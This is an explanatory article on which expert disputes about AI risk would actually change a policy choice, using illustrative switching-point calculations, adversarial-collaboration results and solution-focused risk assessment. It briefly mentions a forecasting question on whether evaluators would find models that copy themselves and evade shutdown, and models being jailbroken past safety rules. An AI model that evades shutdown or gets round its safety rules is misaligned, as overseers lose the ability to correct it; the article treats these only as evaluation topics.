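# Identifying which expert disagreements about AI risk would change a policy decision

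## What makes an expert disagreement matter to a decision

Experts disagree about most aspects of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI), including how likely a large disaster is, what would cause it, how soon it could come, and whether any law would prevent it. A government can leave many of these disagreements unresolved because it would choose the same policy whichever expert is right. A *decisive dispute*, or crux, is a disagreement where the government would prefer a different policy depending on which side is right.

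Governments need to know which expert disputes would change their decisions, because they have to act while experts still disagree. The two international assessments of AI now running also need to identify these disputes: the *International AI Safety Report* (second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) and the annual reports of a United Nations panel, which began with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Both warn governments about the danger of waiting for conclusive evidence.

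### A testing rule with two options

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make developers test advanced AI models before release. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. The rule would cost $20bn and remove a quarter of the chance of one kind of disaster, which would do $1,000bn of damage. The government has two *options*, which are to adopt the rule or to do nothing. Doing nothing counts as an option because it leaves the full risk in place.

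The *baseline risk*, written p, is the chance of the disaster if the government takes no new measure. *Effectiveness* is the share of the baseline risk that a measure removes, here 0.25. If p is 12%, the rule takes away 3 percentage points and leaves 9%. To set those 3 points against a cost in dollars, the government needs an *expected value*: the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A 3% chance of losing $1,000bn has an expected value of −$30bn, so the rule saves an expected $30bn for an outlay of $20bn. In general, in billions of dollars:

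gain over doing nothing = p × effectiveness × loss − cost = p × 0.25 × 1,000 − 20

The gain is zero when p is 8%. If p is higher, the government does better with the rule than doing nothing, and if p is lower, it does worse. The value at which the preferred option changes is the *switching point*.

| An expert's estimate of p | Gain from the rule ($bn) | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −15 | Do nothing |
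| 7% | −2.5 | Do nothing |
| 9% | +2.5 | Adopt the rule |
| 12% | +10 | Adopt the rule |
| 20% | +30 | Adopt the rule |

Suppose one expert says 12% and another says 20%. They value the rule at $10bn and $30bn, but they would give the minister the same advice, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they said 2% and 12% instead, they would give opposite advice, and the decision would depend on which of them was right.

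The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it affects a government's decision. A dispute between experts at 20% and 90% doesn't affect it, because both estimates are above the switching point, while a dispute between experts at 7% and 9% does, because the switching point lies between them. Disputes that affect the decision also differ in how much a mistake costs. A government that acts on 7% when the truth is 9% forgoes $2.5bn, whereas one that acts on 2% when the truth is 12% forgoes $10bn. Decision analysts account for this difference using the value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing.

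Averaging the experts' estimates hides their disagreement. The average of 2% and 12% is 7%, which points to doing nothing, and a minister who saw only that figure would not learn that one of the two advisers wanted the rule. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation*, a study that compared several experts' judgements on restoring rivers, suggests keeping such judgements separate and checking how each one affects the assessment.

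A more basic objection is that nobody can supply p. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues this using a die. You know that one face has a star and that three others may have one. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could fairly answer 1/6, but if asked whether one could come up, you could answer 4/6. The paper treats AI risk as a similar case, in which ignorance matters more than randomness, so a single probability may be the wrong tool. The objection is fair, but in many cases experts' estimates can still be compared with the switching point. An expert who says "somewhere between 10% and 40%" favours the rule as clearly as one who says 12%, because the whole range lies above 8%. An expert who says "between 2% and 30%" does not know which option to recommend, even before anyone else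 disagrees, because that range extends to both sides of 8%.

Governments face versions of this choice now. In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that a British law would have limited effect because most development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. These are claims about effectiveness and cost in the formula, so Reynolds could accept a high p and still reject the rule. US Senate negotiators want Washington to have the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile built their laws around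 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

### Belief cruxes and decisive disputes

People who write about AI risk often use "crux" to mean something other than a decisive dispute. This usage owes much to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops. In CFAR's method for handling disagreements, a belief B is a crux for a belief A if learning that B is false would be enough to make you give up A. In CFAR's example, a disagreement about school uniforms, B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

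The kind of crux depends on what A is. If A is "the government should adopt the testing rule", its crux is a decisive dispute. If A is a forecast, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe this century", its crux is a *belief crux*, a question whose answer would narrow the gap between the experts' beliefs, whether or not it changes any choice. CFAR advises people to put their disagreements in terms of actions where they can, but much of the work on AI risk has gone into forecasts.

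The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a search for belief cruxes, the questions whose answers would most shift each side's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It recruited eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe likely and eleven sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", generalists chosen for their forecasting skill. For eight weeks in 2023 the participants read, argued and proposed questions that would be answered by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute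 expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The estimates of 0.12% and 20% lie on either side of the 8% switching point, but the 8% applies to a disaster that costs $1,000bn. The switching point is the rule's cost divided by the product of its effectiveness and the loss, so it falls as the loss grows. For someone who puts p at 0.12%, the testing rule pays for itself once the loss passes roughly $67,000bn, which is less than the world economy produces in a year. Extinction would cost more than that by any estimate. So if the rule really removed a quarter of the risk of extinction, both groups should want it, despite a more than 160-fold disagreement about p. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both were "too damn high", though that is only one participant's view. The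 result also depends heavily on the assumption that testing removes a quarter of the risk. A sceptic who thinks testing does nothing to prevent extinction has no reason to pay for it at any probability.

Resolving a belief crux can also leave the decision unchanged. In the running example, a finding that moved one expert from 20% to 12% would close the whole gap with a colleague at 12%, but the government would still make the same decision. By contrast, a finding that moved the colleague at 9% down to 7% would barely change that colleague's belief but would reverse their advice.

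Whether an expert disagreement matters to a decision depends on the options being considered. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, includes writers from two opposed camps. The AI 2027 group expects AI to transform the world within a decade. Its three members' median dates for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and cheaper, range from 2030 to 2035. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change, of the kind that electricity brought. Yet all of them want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training and at the end of it. At least as far as these writers are concerned, a government deciding whether to require audits doesn't need to settle the dates. The dates might well matter if it were deciding whether to halt training altogether.

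This is also a reason not to wait for experts to agree. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but neither group changed the other's views much.

The distinction between what changes a belief and what changes a choice goes back to the origins of decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. The statistician Howard Raiffa taught standard statistics at Columbia University in the 1950s and came to think its methods of inference were largely irrelevant to decisions, as he recalls in *Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002). At Harvard, he joined Robert Schlaifer, a classicist who had taught himself statistics to teach business students. They published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961 and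 collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford, to use in business decisions. Ronald Howard of Stanford first used the name "decision analysis" in a 1966 paper, according to Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, though Raiffa had arrived at the same name independently.

### Facts, definitions and values

Experts can disagree about facts (including forecasts and claims about causes), definitions or values. Resolving any of these kinds of disagreement can change a policy decision, and the kind determines who can resolve it and how.

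Disputes about facts are the most familiar kind, and they seem to dominate the argument over AI catastrophe. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, about 40% of the contradictions concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. Values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about AI companions and human relationships, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. These figures cover only arguments made on one podcast, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models inferred about 42% of the value premises. A count of contradictions also doesn't show which ones would change a decision. For example, two ministers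 who accept the same forecast could still choose differently because of a dispute over values that was rare on the podcast.

Different definitions can change a decision even when experts agree on how likely every event is. Suppose two experts both see a 5% chance of a $1,000bn disaster from an AI system that escapes its operators' control, and a separate 7% chance of one from criminals who misuse such a system. One counts only loss of control as an "AI disaster" and reports 5%, while the other counts both and reports 12%. An official using the formula would adopt the rule at 12% but not at 5%. The government can settle this dispute quickly by saying which harms it wants the rule to prevent, whereas research cannot settle it.

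Deciding how large a harm must be to count raises the same difficulty. A bill that the AI company Anthropic has proposed would apply only where 50 deaths or $1bn of damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A forecaster considering that threshold should give a much higher probability than one considering $1,000bn of damage, and an official who mistook the first probability for the second would overstate the case for the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's results show how much the question can affect the answer. When it asked its two groups about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including deep falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The institute had changed the period as well as the definition, so the change in the medians cannot all be attributed to the definition.

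People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about a policy because they hold different values. Suppose two officials agree that p is 5%, that the rule removes a quarter of it and that the disaster would cost $1,000bn. One treats every dollar alike and values the rule at −$7.5bn. The other thinks a single enormous loss is worse than the same sum spread over many small ones, so she counts each dollar of the disaster's cost twice and values the rule at +$5bn. The second attitude is common. Smith and von Winterfeldt trace its formal treatment to Daniel Bernoulli, who noticed in 1738 that people do not follow expected value when they buy insurance. He proposed that they maximise expected *utility*, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to them. The government and the people it answers to should decide how much weight a public loss deserves, and AI experts have no special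 standing on that question.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can shift disagreements over forecasts, and research and critical tests can narrow disagreements over causes, while disagreements over definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation. Many real disputes combine these types. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both told the podcast that AI will eliminate jobs. They differed on whether the gains will spread widely, which wage and ownership data could eventually show. They also differed on whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help to those it harms. A government that waits for better data will still have to answer that second question.

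## Listing the policy options before the disagreements

The testing rule has a switching point of 8% because the government in the example compares it with only one alternative, doing nothing. If officials add another option, the switching points move, and different expert disputes start to matter. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that they also consider a reporting rule. Developers would have to tell the government about dangerous abilities and serious incidents, but they would not have to test anything. The rule costs $2bn and removes 5% of the baseline risk, and the government would adopt one rule or the other. In billions of dollars, with the same $1,000bn disaster:

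gain from reporting = p × 0.05 × 1,000 − 2

Reporting beats doing nothing once p passes 4%. Testing costs $18bn more than reporting and removes 25% of the risk rather than 5%, so it is worth the extra money only if p × 0.20 × 1,000 exceeds 18, meaning p is above 9%. The government therefore does best by doing nothing when p is below 4%, choosing reporting between 4% and 9%, and choosing testing above 9%. The old switching point of 8% no longer matters, because at 8% testing only breaks even while reporting gains $2bn.

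| An expert's estimate of p | Gain from reporting ($bn) | Gain from testing ($bn) | Best of two options (nothing, testing) | Best of three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1 | −15 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 5% | +0.5 | −7.5 | Do nothing | Reporting |
| 7% | +1.5 | −2.5 | Do nothing | Reporting |
| 8.5% | +2.25 | +1.25 | Testing | Reporting |
| 12% | +4 | +10 | Testing | Testing |

Adding a policy option can change which disagreements matter even when no expert's estimate of the risk changes. If the minister's only options are doing nothing and testing, experts who put p at 2% and 5% both advise doing nothing, so she can ignore their disagreement. If reporting is also an option, the expert at 5% recommends it and the expert at 2% doesn't, so her decision depends on which of them is right. Experts at 7% and 8.5% give opposite advice about testing when there are two options, but both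 recommend reporting when there are three.

An official who collected the disagreements before listing the options would probably pursue the wrong disagreement. She would pay for research to find out whether p is nearer 7% or 8.5%, and overlook the dispute over whether it is nearer 2% or 5%. She would also miss the disputes that a new option raises, such as how much developers would disclose under a reporting rule.

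### Starting a risk assessment from the options

Specialists in chemical and environmental risk had this argument long before anyone had it about AI. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council described a model in which assessing a risk is conceptually separate from deciding what to do about it. Many agencies took this to mean that assessors should measure the danger first, then pass the result to officials, who would consider remedies. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008), written for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), kept the separation but changed the order. Under its approach, when the agency receives a sign of possible harm, assessors would first ask what options exist for reducing the hazard and how their work could help compare them.

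The committee's reasons were mostly practical. Assessors who don't know what the decision is have no obvious stopping point, and they can delay the decision with detailed studies of uncertainties that don't affect it. The committee wrote that risk assessment "is of little usefulness, and can even waste resources" if it doesn't help to distinguish between the options.

Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the University of Pennsylvania who served on the committee, developed the idea further as *solution-focused risk assessment*. *Two Complementary Governance Approaches to Maximizing Net Societal Benefit from Synthetic Biology* (Finkel, Maynard and colleagues, 2011) applies it to the engineering of living cells to make products or do jobs. Regulators usually ask whether a new application's benefits exceed its risks, which can only be answered yes or no. Finkel and his co-authors start from the human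 need the application would meet, and ask whether it offers enough extra benefit over existing ways of meeting that need to justify any extra risk.

The question a regulator starts with affects which scientific disputes matter. *Channeling Synthetic Biology Through "Solution-Focused Risk Assessment"* (Finkel, 2014) gives the example of plastic water bottles. If a regulator asks how much of each of five chemicals to allow in the plastic, every dispute about their toxicity could change the answer. If the regulator instead asks how to give people cold drinking water with 29 billion fewer bottles a year, the answer might be public fountains, and the regulator would not need to settle the toxicity.

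Finkel takes the same approach to mosquitoes engineered to carry a lethal gene, which reduce dengue fever by cutting the mosquito population. Critics worry about a short-term spike in disease and about harm to animals that eat mosquitoes. Finkel compares these risks with the drawbacks of the alternatives: pesticides damage ecosystems, nets and repellents work less well, introduced predators can upset the local ecology, and in 2014 no vaccine was available. A dispute over harm to mosquito-eating animals might decide the policy when the only choice is whether to release the mosquitoes. When the realistic alternative is more spraying, it matters only if the engineered mosquitoes could do more damage than the pesticide. *A solution-focused comparative risk assessment* later applied this kind of comparison to the mosquito that the company Oxitec developed.

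Listing the options early can also give experts an easier question. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified planning problem based on Boston's reservoirs. The analysts began with one option, leaving the reservoirs as they were, and a goal of a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss that goal, which split the possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the "too dry" group was, instead of producing a detailed regional forecast for planners to design policies around. Two scientists who disagree about the exact rainfall may still agree on how likely a too-dry climate is.

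Helgeson points out that when analysts draw the line between good and bad climates around one option, the line may fit the other options badly and bias the comparison for or against the option they started from. The usual response is to repeat the exercise starting from a different option. The testing example avoids this problem because its formula measures every option against the same baseline, so the ranking would be the same whichever baseline an official picked.

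Other bodies have adopted the committee's recommended order. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a four-phase framework for decisions about environmental risks, whose first phase includes identifying the options. *Exploring the 'solution space' is key* describes a European project that applied the committee's model to chemical pollution of surface waters. These examples suggest that the order is workable, but they are much weaker evidence that it leads to better decisions.

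The editorial *Risk assessment in toxicology* summarises a paper by Goldstein, who saw advantages in Finkel's concept but questioned how far it departs from current practice. The committee itself acknowledged that earlier reports had told agencies to consider a range of options, and said that its main change was to move this step to the beginning. The order matters because a dispute has no switching point until somebody has named the options on either side of it.

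More worryingly, options chosen early may narrow the science. If assessors study only what would help choose among the listed options, they can miss a danger that none of those options addresses. For example, an official who lists only rules for testing AI models before release has no reason to ask experts about accidents inside a company's laboratory during training. The committee therefore treated the first list as provisional. In the National Academies' *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, the chapter of the same book on putting the model into practice, the committee expects officials to revise, delete and add options as the assessment proceeds.

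That answer works only if somebody notices the missing danger. The committee's process begins when a sign of harm arrives, so some scientists have to look for such signs without starting from a list of options. A government can sensibly start from the options when it commissions an assessment for a decision, but it would be unwise to fund only research that bears on the options it already has.

### Drawing up the list

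The list of policy options depends on who is deciding and by when. A governor with a bill on the desk can sign or veto it, while a legislature can rewrite it. In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics how the state should govern AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that experts disagree about the probability of severe harms, and that the state needs to develop an approach anyway. They discussed several measures between doing nothing and strict control, including publishing information about models, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harmful incidents. Experts who disagree about signing a strict bill might well agree on some of these.

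The deadline for a decision limits the policy options and the research that can help. A government that has to act within three months cannot choose a rule that needs an inspectorate it has not yet trained, and a five-year study would finish too late to inform its choice.

It helps to write down the goal before the measures, because "reduce the chance of this disaster by 2030" brings more options to mind than "decide whether to require tests". For example, someone might suggest spending the $20bn on protecting whatever the disaster would damage, which would reduce the loss rather than p.

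The list should include doing nothing, and the National Research Council wanted assessors to estimate the risk under that option along with the effects of the others. Its description should state that existing laws stay in force and developers continue their voluntary testing, so p in the formula is the risk under those conditions. If one expert assumes voluntary testing will continue and another assumes it will stop, they may report different values of p without disagreeing about anything else.

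People tend to leave out options that unfold in stages, because a debate usually concerns a single act. Helgeson describes Adaptive Policymaking, in which planners attach triggers to a policy in advance. In an example based on Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the managers monitor aircraft emissions and raise landing fees for polluting planes if emissions increase by more than 10%. The government in the testing example could adopt the reporting rule now and commit to testing if the reports raise its estimate of p above 9%. It could also adopt the testing rule for three years and let it lapse unless the legislature renews it. Experts who agree about p could still disagree about a plan with a trigger, because the trigger is useless if the reports would not reveal the danger in time.

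Experts can estimate the cost and effect of an option only if they know who must comply, what those people must do, who checks and what happens to anyone who refuses. "Third-party evaluation", one of the measures that Bommasani and colleagues discuss, could mean compulsory audits, or legal protection for outside researchers who choose to examine a model. Two experts who disagree about whether it works may have different policies in mind.

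Small details can move the switching points. The example treats reporting and testing as alternatives, but suppose the government could adopt both and their effects added up. The package would cost $22bn and remove 30% of the risk, and it would beat reporting alone whenever p was above 8%. The experts at 7% and 8.5% would again be on opposite sides of a switching point.

Whenever the options change, officials need to go through the disputes again. This is often quick, because many new options would never be the best choice. Suppose someone proposes a licensing rule that would cost $15bn and remove 10% of the risk. At every value of p, at least one of doing nothing, reporting and testing is better, so nobody has to refine the estimates for licensing unless they might be badly wrong.

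No list of options is complete. Helgeson quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron: "I cannot choose it if I do not think of it." The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Helgeson also cites, suggests either choosing from the available options or postponing the decision to look for more, perhaps with a temporary measure in the meantime. In the example, the reporting rule could be the temporary measure.

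### Who controls the list

Whoever lists the options can change the recommendation without changing any estimate. If the government's experts agree that p is 8.5%, a minister who wants testing can get that advice by leaving reporting off the list, because testing then beats the only alternative, doing nothing. If the experts agree that p is 7%, a minister who wants to do nothing can get that advice by the same omission.

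Interested parties know that the way a problem is described affects which options are considered. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) notes that a waste problem can be described as too much waste, too little recycling or too little disposal capacity, and that waste haulers usually prefer to solve the shortage of capacity rather than the excess of waste. The book also found that official descriptions of a risk often omit fairness, prevention and people's rights, and that including them can change which options an agency considers. In AI policy, Anthropic, a company subject to the rules, has proposed a bill. The bill can stay on the list of options, but its source is a good reason to include other people's proposals too.

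*Science and Decisions* offers some protection against steering. It says that officials' preferences must not influence how assessors evaluate the options. It also recommends that the EPA set up an options-development team, which the National Academies describe as a group of senior staff from the main regulatory programmes, the legal office, the research office and elsewhere. The team would state the problem explicitly and define a preliminary set of options. A team drawn from one agency will share that agency's habits, so it does little to answer the objection. The report's call for people outside the agency to take part from the start is more useful. Officials could strengthen this protection by publishing the list and giving a written reason for each proposal they reject.

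Hiding the policy options from assessors gives less protection than it seems to. Some people prefer it so that nobody can skew the science towards a favoured option, but a minister can still tell assessors to make the risk look smaller. Every decision also has a list of options behind it, and if that list is only in the minister's head, nobody else can see which options are missing.

### All-or-nothing choices and "impossible" options

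When a debate offers only yes or no, a dispute can look decisive because the middle options are missing. For example, a government that saw only "test or do nothing" might delay for years while the experts at 7% and 8.5% argued, although a reporting rule would suit them both. Framing the 2026 dispute over the pace of AI development as "pause or carry on" creates the same danger. Sometimes, though, the middle options don't work. An expert who thinks that reporting would remove none of the risk is right to see a straight choice between testing and nothing. Analysts can find out by asking what each middle option would achieve.

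Officials also drop options they think are politically impossible, which can hide a disagreement that would change the decision. Suppose they remove testing from the list and leave only reporting and doing nothing. Experts at 7% and 12% now both recommend reporting, so their disagreement appears not to affect the decision and nobody investigates it. If the expert at 12% is right, the government gives up $6bn by choosing reporting over testing, and if p is 20%, it gives up $22bn. If testing stayed on the list, the minister would at least know how much the political obstacle was costing.

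Political limits also differ between countries, as the British and US Senate positions on testing show, and they can change quickly. If a serious incident suddenly made testing politically acceptable, a government that had never examined the option would have to choose in a hurry, without knowing that the decision depended on whether p was above 9%.

Analysing every unpopular idea in depth would waste time and could make the exercise easier to dismiss. A rough estimate is usually enough to show whether an option could be the best choice. Officials can reasonably drop an option that nobody could carry out by the decision date. Whether voters or other ministers would accept the rest is a political judgement, and ministers will judge better if they know what they would lose by rejecting an option.

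## Asking experts questions that can be tested against a choice

Once officials have a list of options, they need expert estimates that the usual question about AI risk will not produce. When asked "What is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe?", each expert has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, what period the question covers, and what governments do during that period. Officials also cannot tell from an answer of 12% whether a rule would help.

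The probability experts give for an "AI disaster" can vary widely depending on how the term is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert's estimate for 2050 was 5% if AI advances rapidly and 1% if it advances slowly.

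### Naming the harm, the date and the option

In the running example, an official could ask, "What is the chance that, by the end of 2030, an accident or attack involving an advanced AI model does at least $1,000bn of damage?" She would ask this once supposing that the government does nothing new, once supposing that it adopts the reporting rule, and once supposing that it adopts the testing rule. Two experts might answer as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

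| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with no new rule | 12% | 20% |
| Chance with the reporting rule | 11.4% | 19% |
| Chance with the testing rule | 9% | 19% |
| Gain from reporting ($bn) | +4 | +8 |
| Gain from testing ($bn) | +10 | −10 |
| Preferred option | Testing | Reporting |

Expert A's answers match the effects used in the example so far. Expert B is more worried about AI but thinks tests would find nothing that reports would miss, so B recommends the cheaper rule. If the official had asked only for the chance of a disaster, she would have wrongly concluded that B supported testing more strongly than A.

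The official should also ask for a range on how much the rule would reduce the risk. Suppose A gives ranges only for the risk itself, 5% to 25% with no new rule and 4% to 19% with testing. The ranges overlap so much that A seems unsure whether testing helps at all. But A may be quite sure that testing removes a quarter of the risk, whatever the risk is.

She should ask for reasons too, which will show whether A and B have the same version of the rule in mind.

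The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, comes close to this form of questioning. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled generalist forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when the institute asked them to suppose that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that models were protected against "jailbreaking", or being tricked into ignoring their safety rules, and that companies selling synthetic genetic material were legally required to screen customers and orders.

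If those medians are right, the safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk in that scenario, which is the effectiveness figure to use in the formula. An official would still need to know what the safeguards cost and what each would achieve alone.

Conditional answers also remain useful if the forecast of the condition is wrong. Most participants thought no AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The institute had also asked what the risk would be if a system did this, and the median answer was 1.5%.

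### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute used a different kind of question in its 2023 search for belief cruxes, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would shift their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project chose two groups of eleven people for their opposing views. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

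The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The sceptics' median forecast barely moved. The concerned group's fell by five percentage points, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited the growing response to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

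Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, and about an hour on each of four versions that were more rigorous. For every question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability they would then give to an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe that a "no" would imply.

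The best short-term question was whether METR would find models that could copy themselves and evade shutdown. The institute ranked all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant by how much this question would narrow the gap between them. Its effect is easiest to see in the middle pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

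- If the answer is yes, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap widens to about 30.3 points.
- If the answer is no, Blake stays at about 0.20% and Yael falls to 19.4%, and the gap narrows to 19.2 points.

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the institute combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected reduction of about one point. The institute's own calculation, which uses a logarithmic scale, gives 1.2.

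The reduction is small partly for a mathematical reason. Yael's 22.9% is already an average of what she would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Weighting the two gaps by Yael's own 31.5% gives 22.7 points again. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

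Modest shifts in belief are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

### How the institute scores a question

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. *Value of discrimination* is the expected narrowing of the gap between two people, as with Blake and Yael. *Value of information* is the expected change in one person's belief. The formula for value of information starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is certain and highest when they are at 50%:

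value of information = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show a dangerous ability by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty. The institute reports the reduction as a share, the "percentage of maximum", because a sceptic at 0.1% starts with much less uncertainty than someone at 25%.

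By this measure, the sceptics' most informative short-term question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Some popular topics, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year, scored zero for the median person in both groups.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for a better way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that estimate a lot. A chain of these events, each conditional on the one before, forms a conditional tree. The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change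 their own estimates.

The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question overall was about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding badly. Learning the answer to it would remove 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average, against 0.28% for the best website question. However, every score came from the same eight people, and the method took a lot of work.

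Language models could eventually do some of that work. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to propose questions that would inform 293 forecasts on a betting market, then measured how far the market price moved when each answer arrived. The strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that measured price moves at random times. More capable models wrote better questions, so newer models may do better.

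### Scores for beliefs and consequences for choices

These scores identify belief cruxes. The name "value of information" is misleading, because decision analysts use it for how much an answer would improve a decision, and the institute's measure doesn't include any options to choose between.

In the running example, one expert puts p at 8.5% and thinks a study is equally likely to move her to 9.5% or 7.5%. By the institute's measure, the study would remove about 0.2% of her uncertainty. But her advice depends on the result, because she would recommend testing at 9.5% and reporting at 7.5%. Another expert is at 40% and expects a different study to move him to 60% or 20%. That study would remove about 13% of his uncertainty, roughly sixty times as much, but he would recommend testing either way.

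Measuring the gap between two experts has the same problem. The table shows three findings, again with illustrative numbers, for a choice between doing nothing, reporting and testing.

| Finding | Estimates of p before | Estimates of p after | Advice before | Advice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing removes only 10% of the risk, not 25% | 12% and 20% | 12% and 20% | Both testing | Both reporting |
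| The danger is greater than both experts thought | 7% and 8.5% | 10% and 11.5% | Both reporting | Both testing |
| The more optimistic expert overlooked a danger | 5% and 8.5% | 8.5% and 8.5% | Both reporting | Both reporting |

After the finding about testing, the two experts are still eight points apart, but both reverse their advice. If questions were ranked by how much they reduce disagreement between experts, the one about testing would come last.

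A real trial shows how a small change in belief could matter. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a trial with 153 novices to test whether LLMs helped with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with LLMs would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. After 65 of the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 converged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

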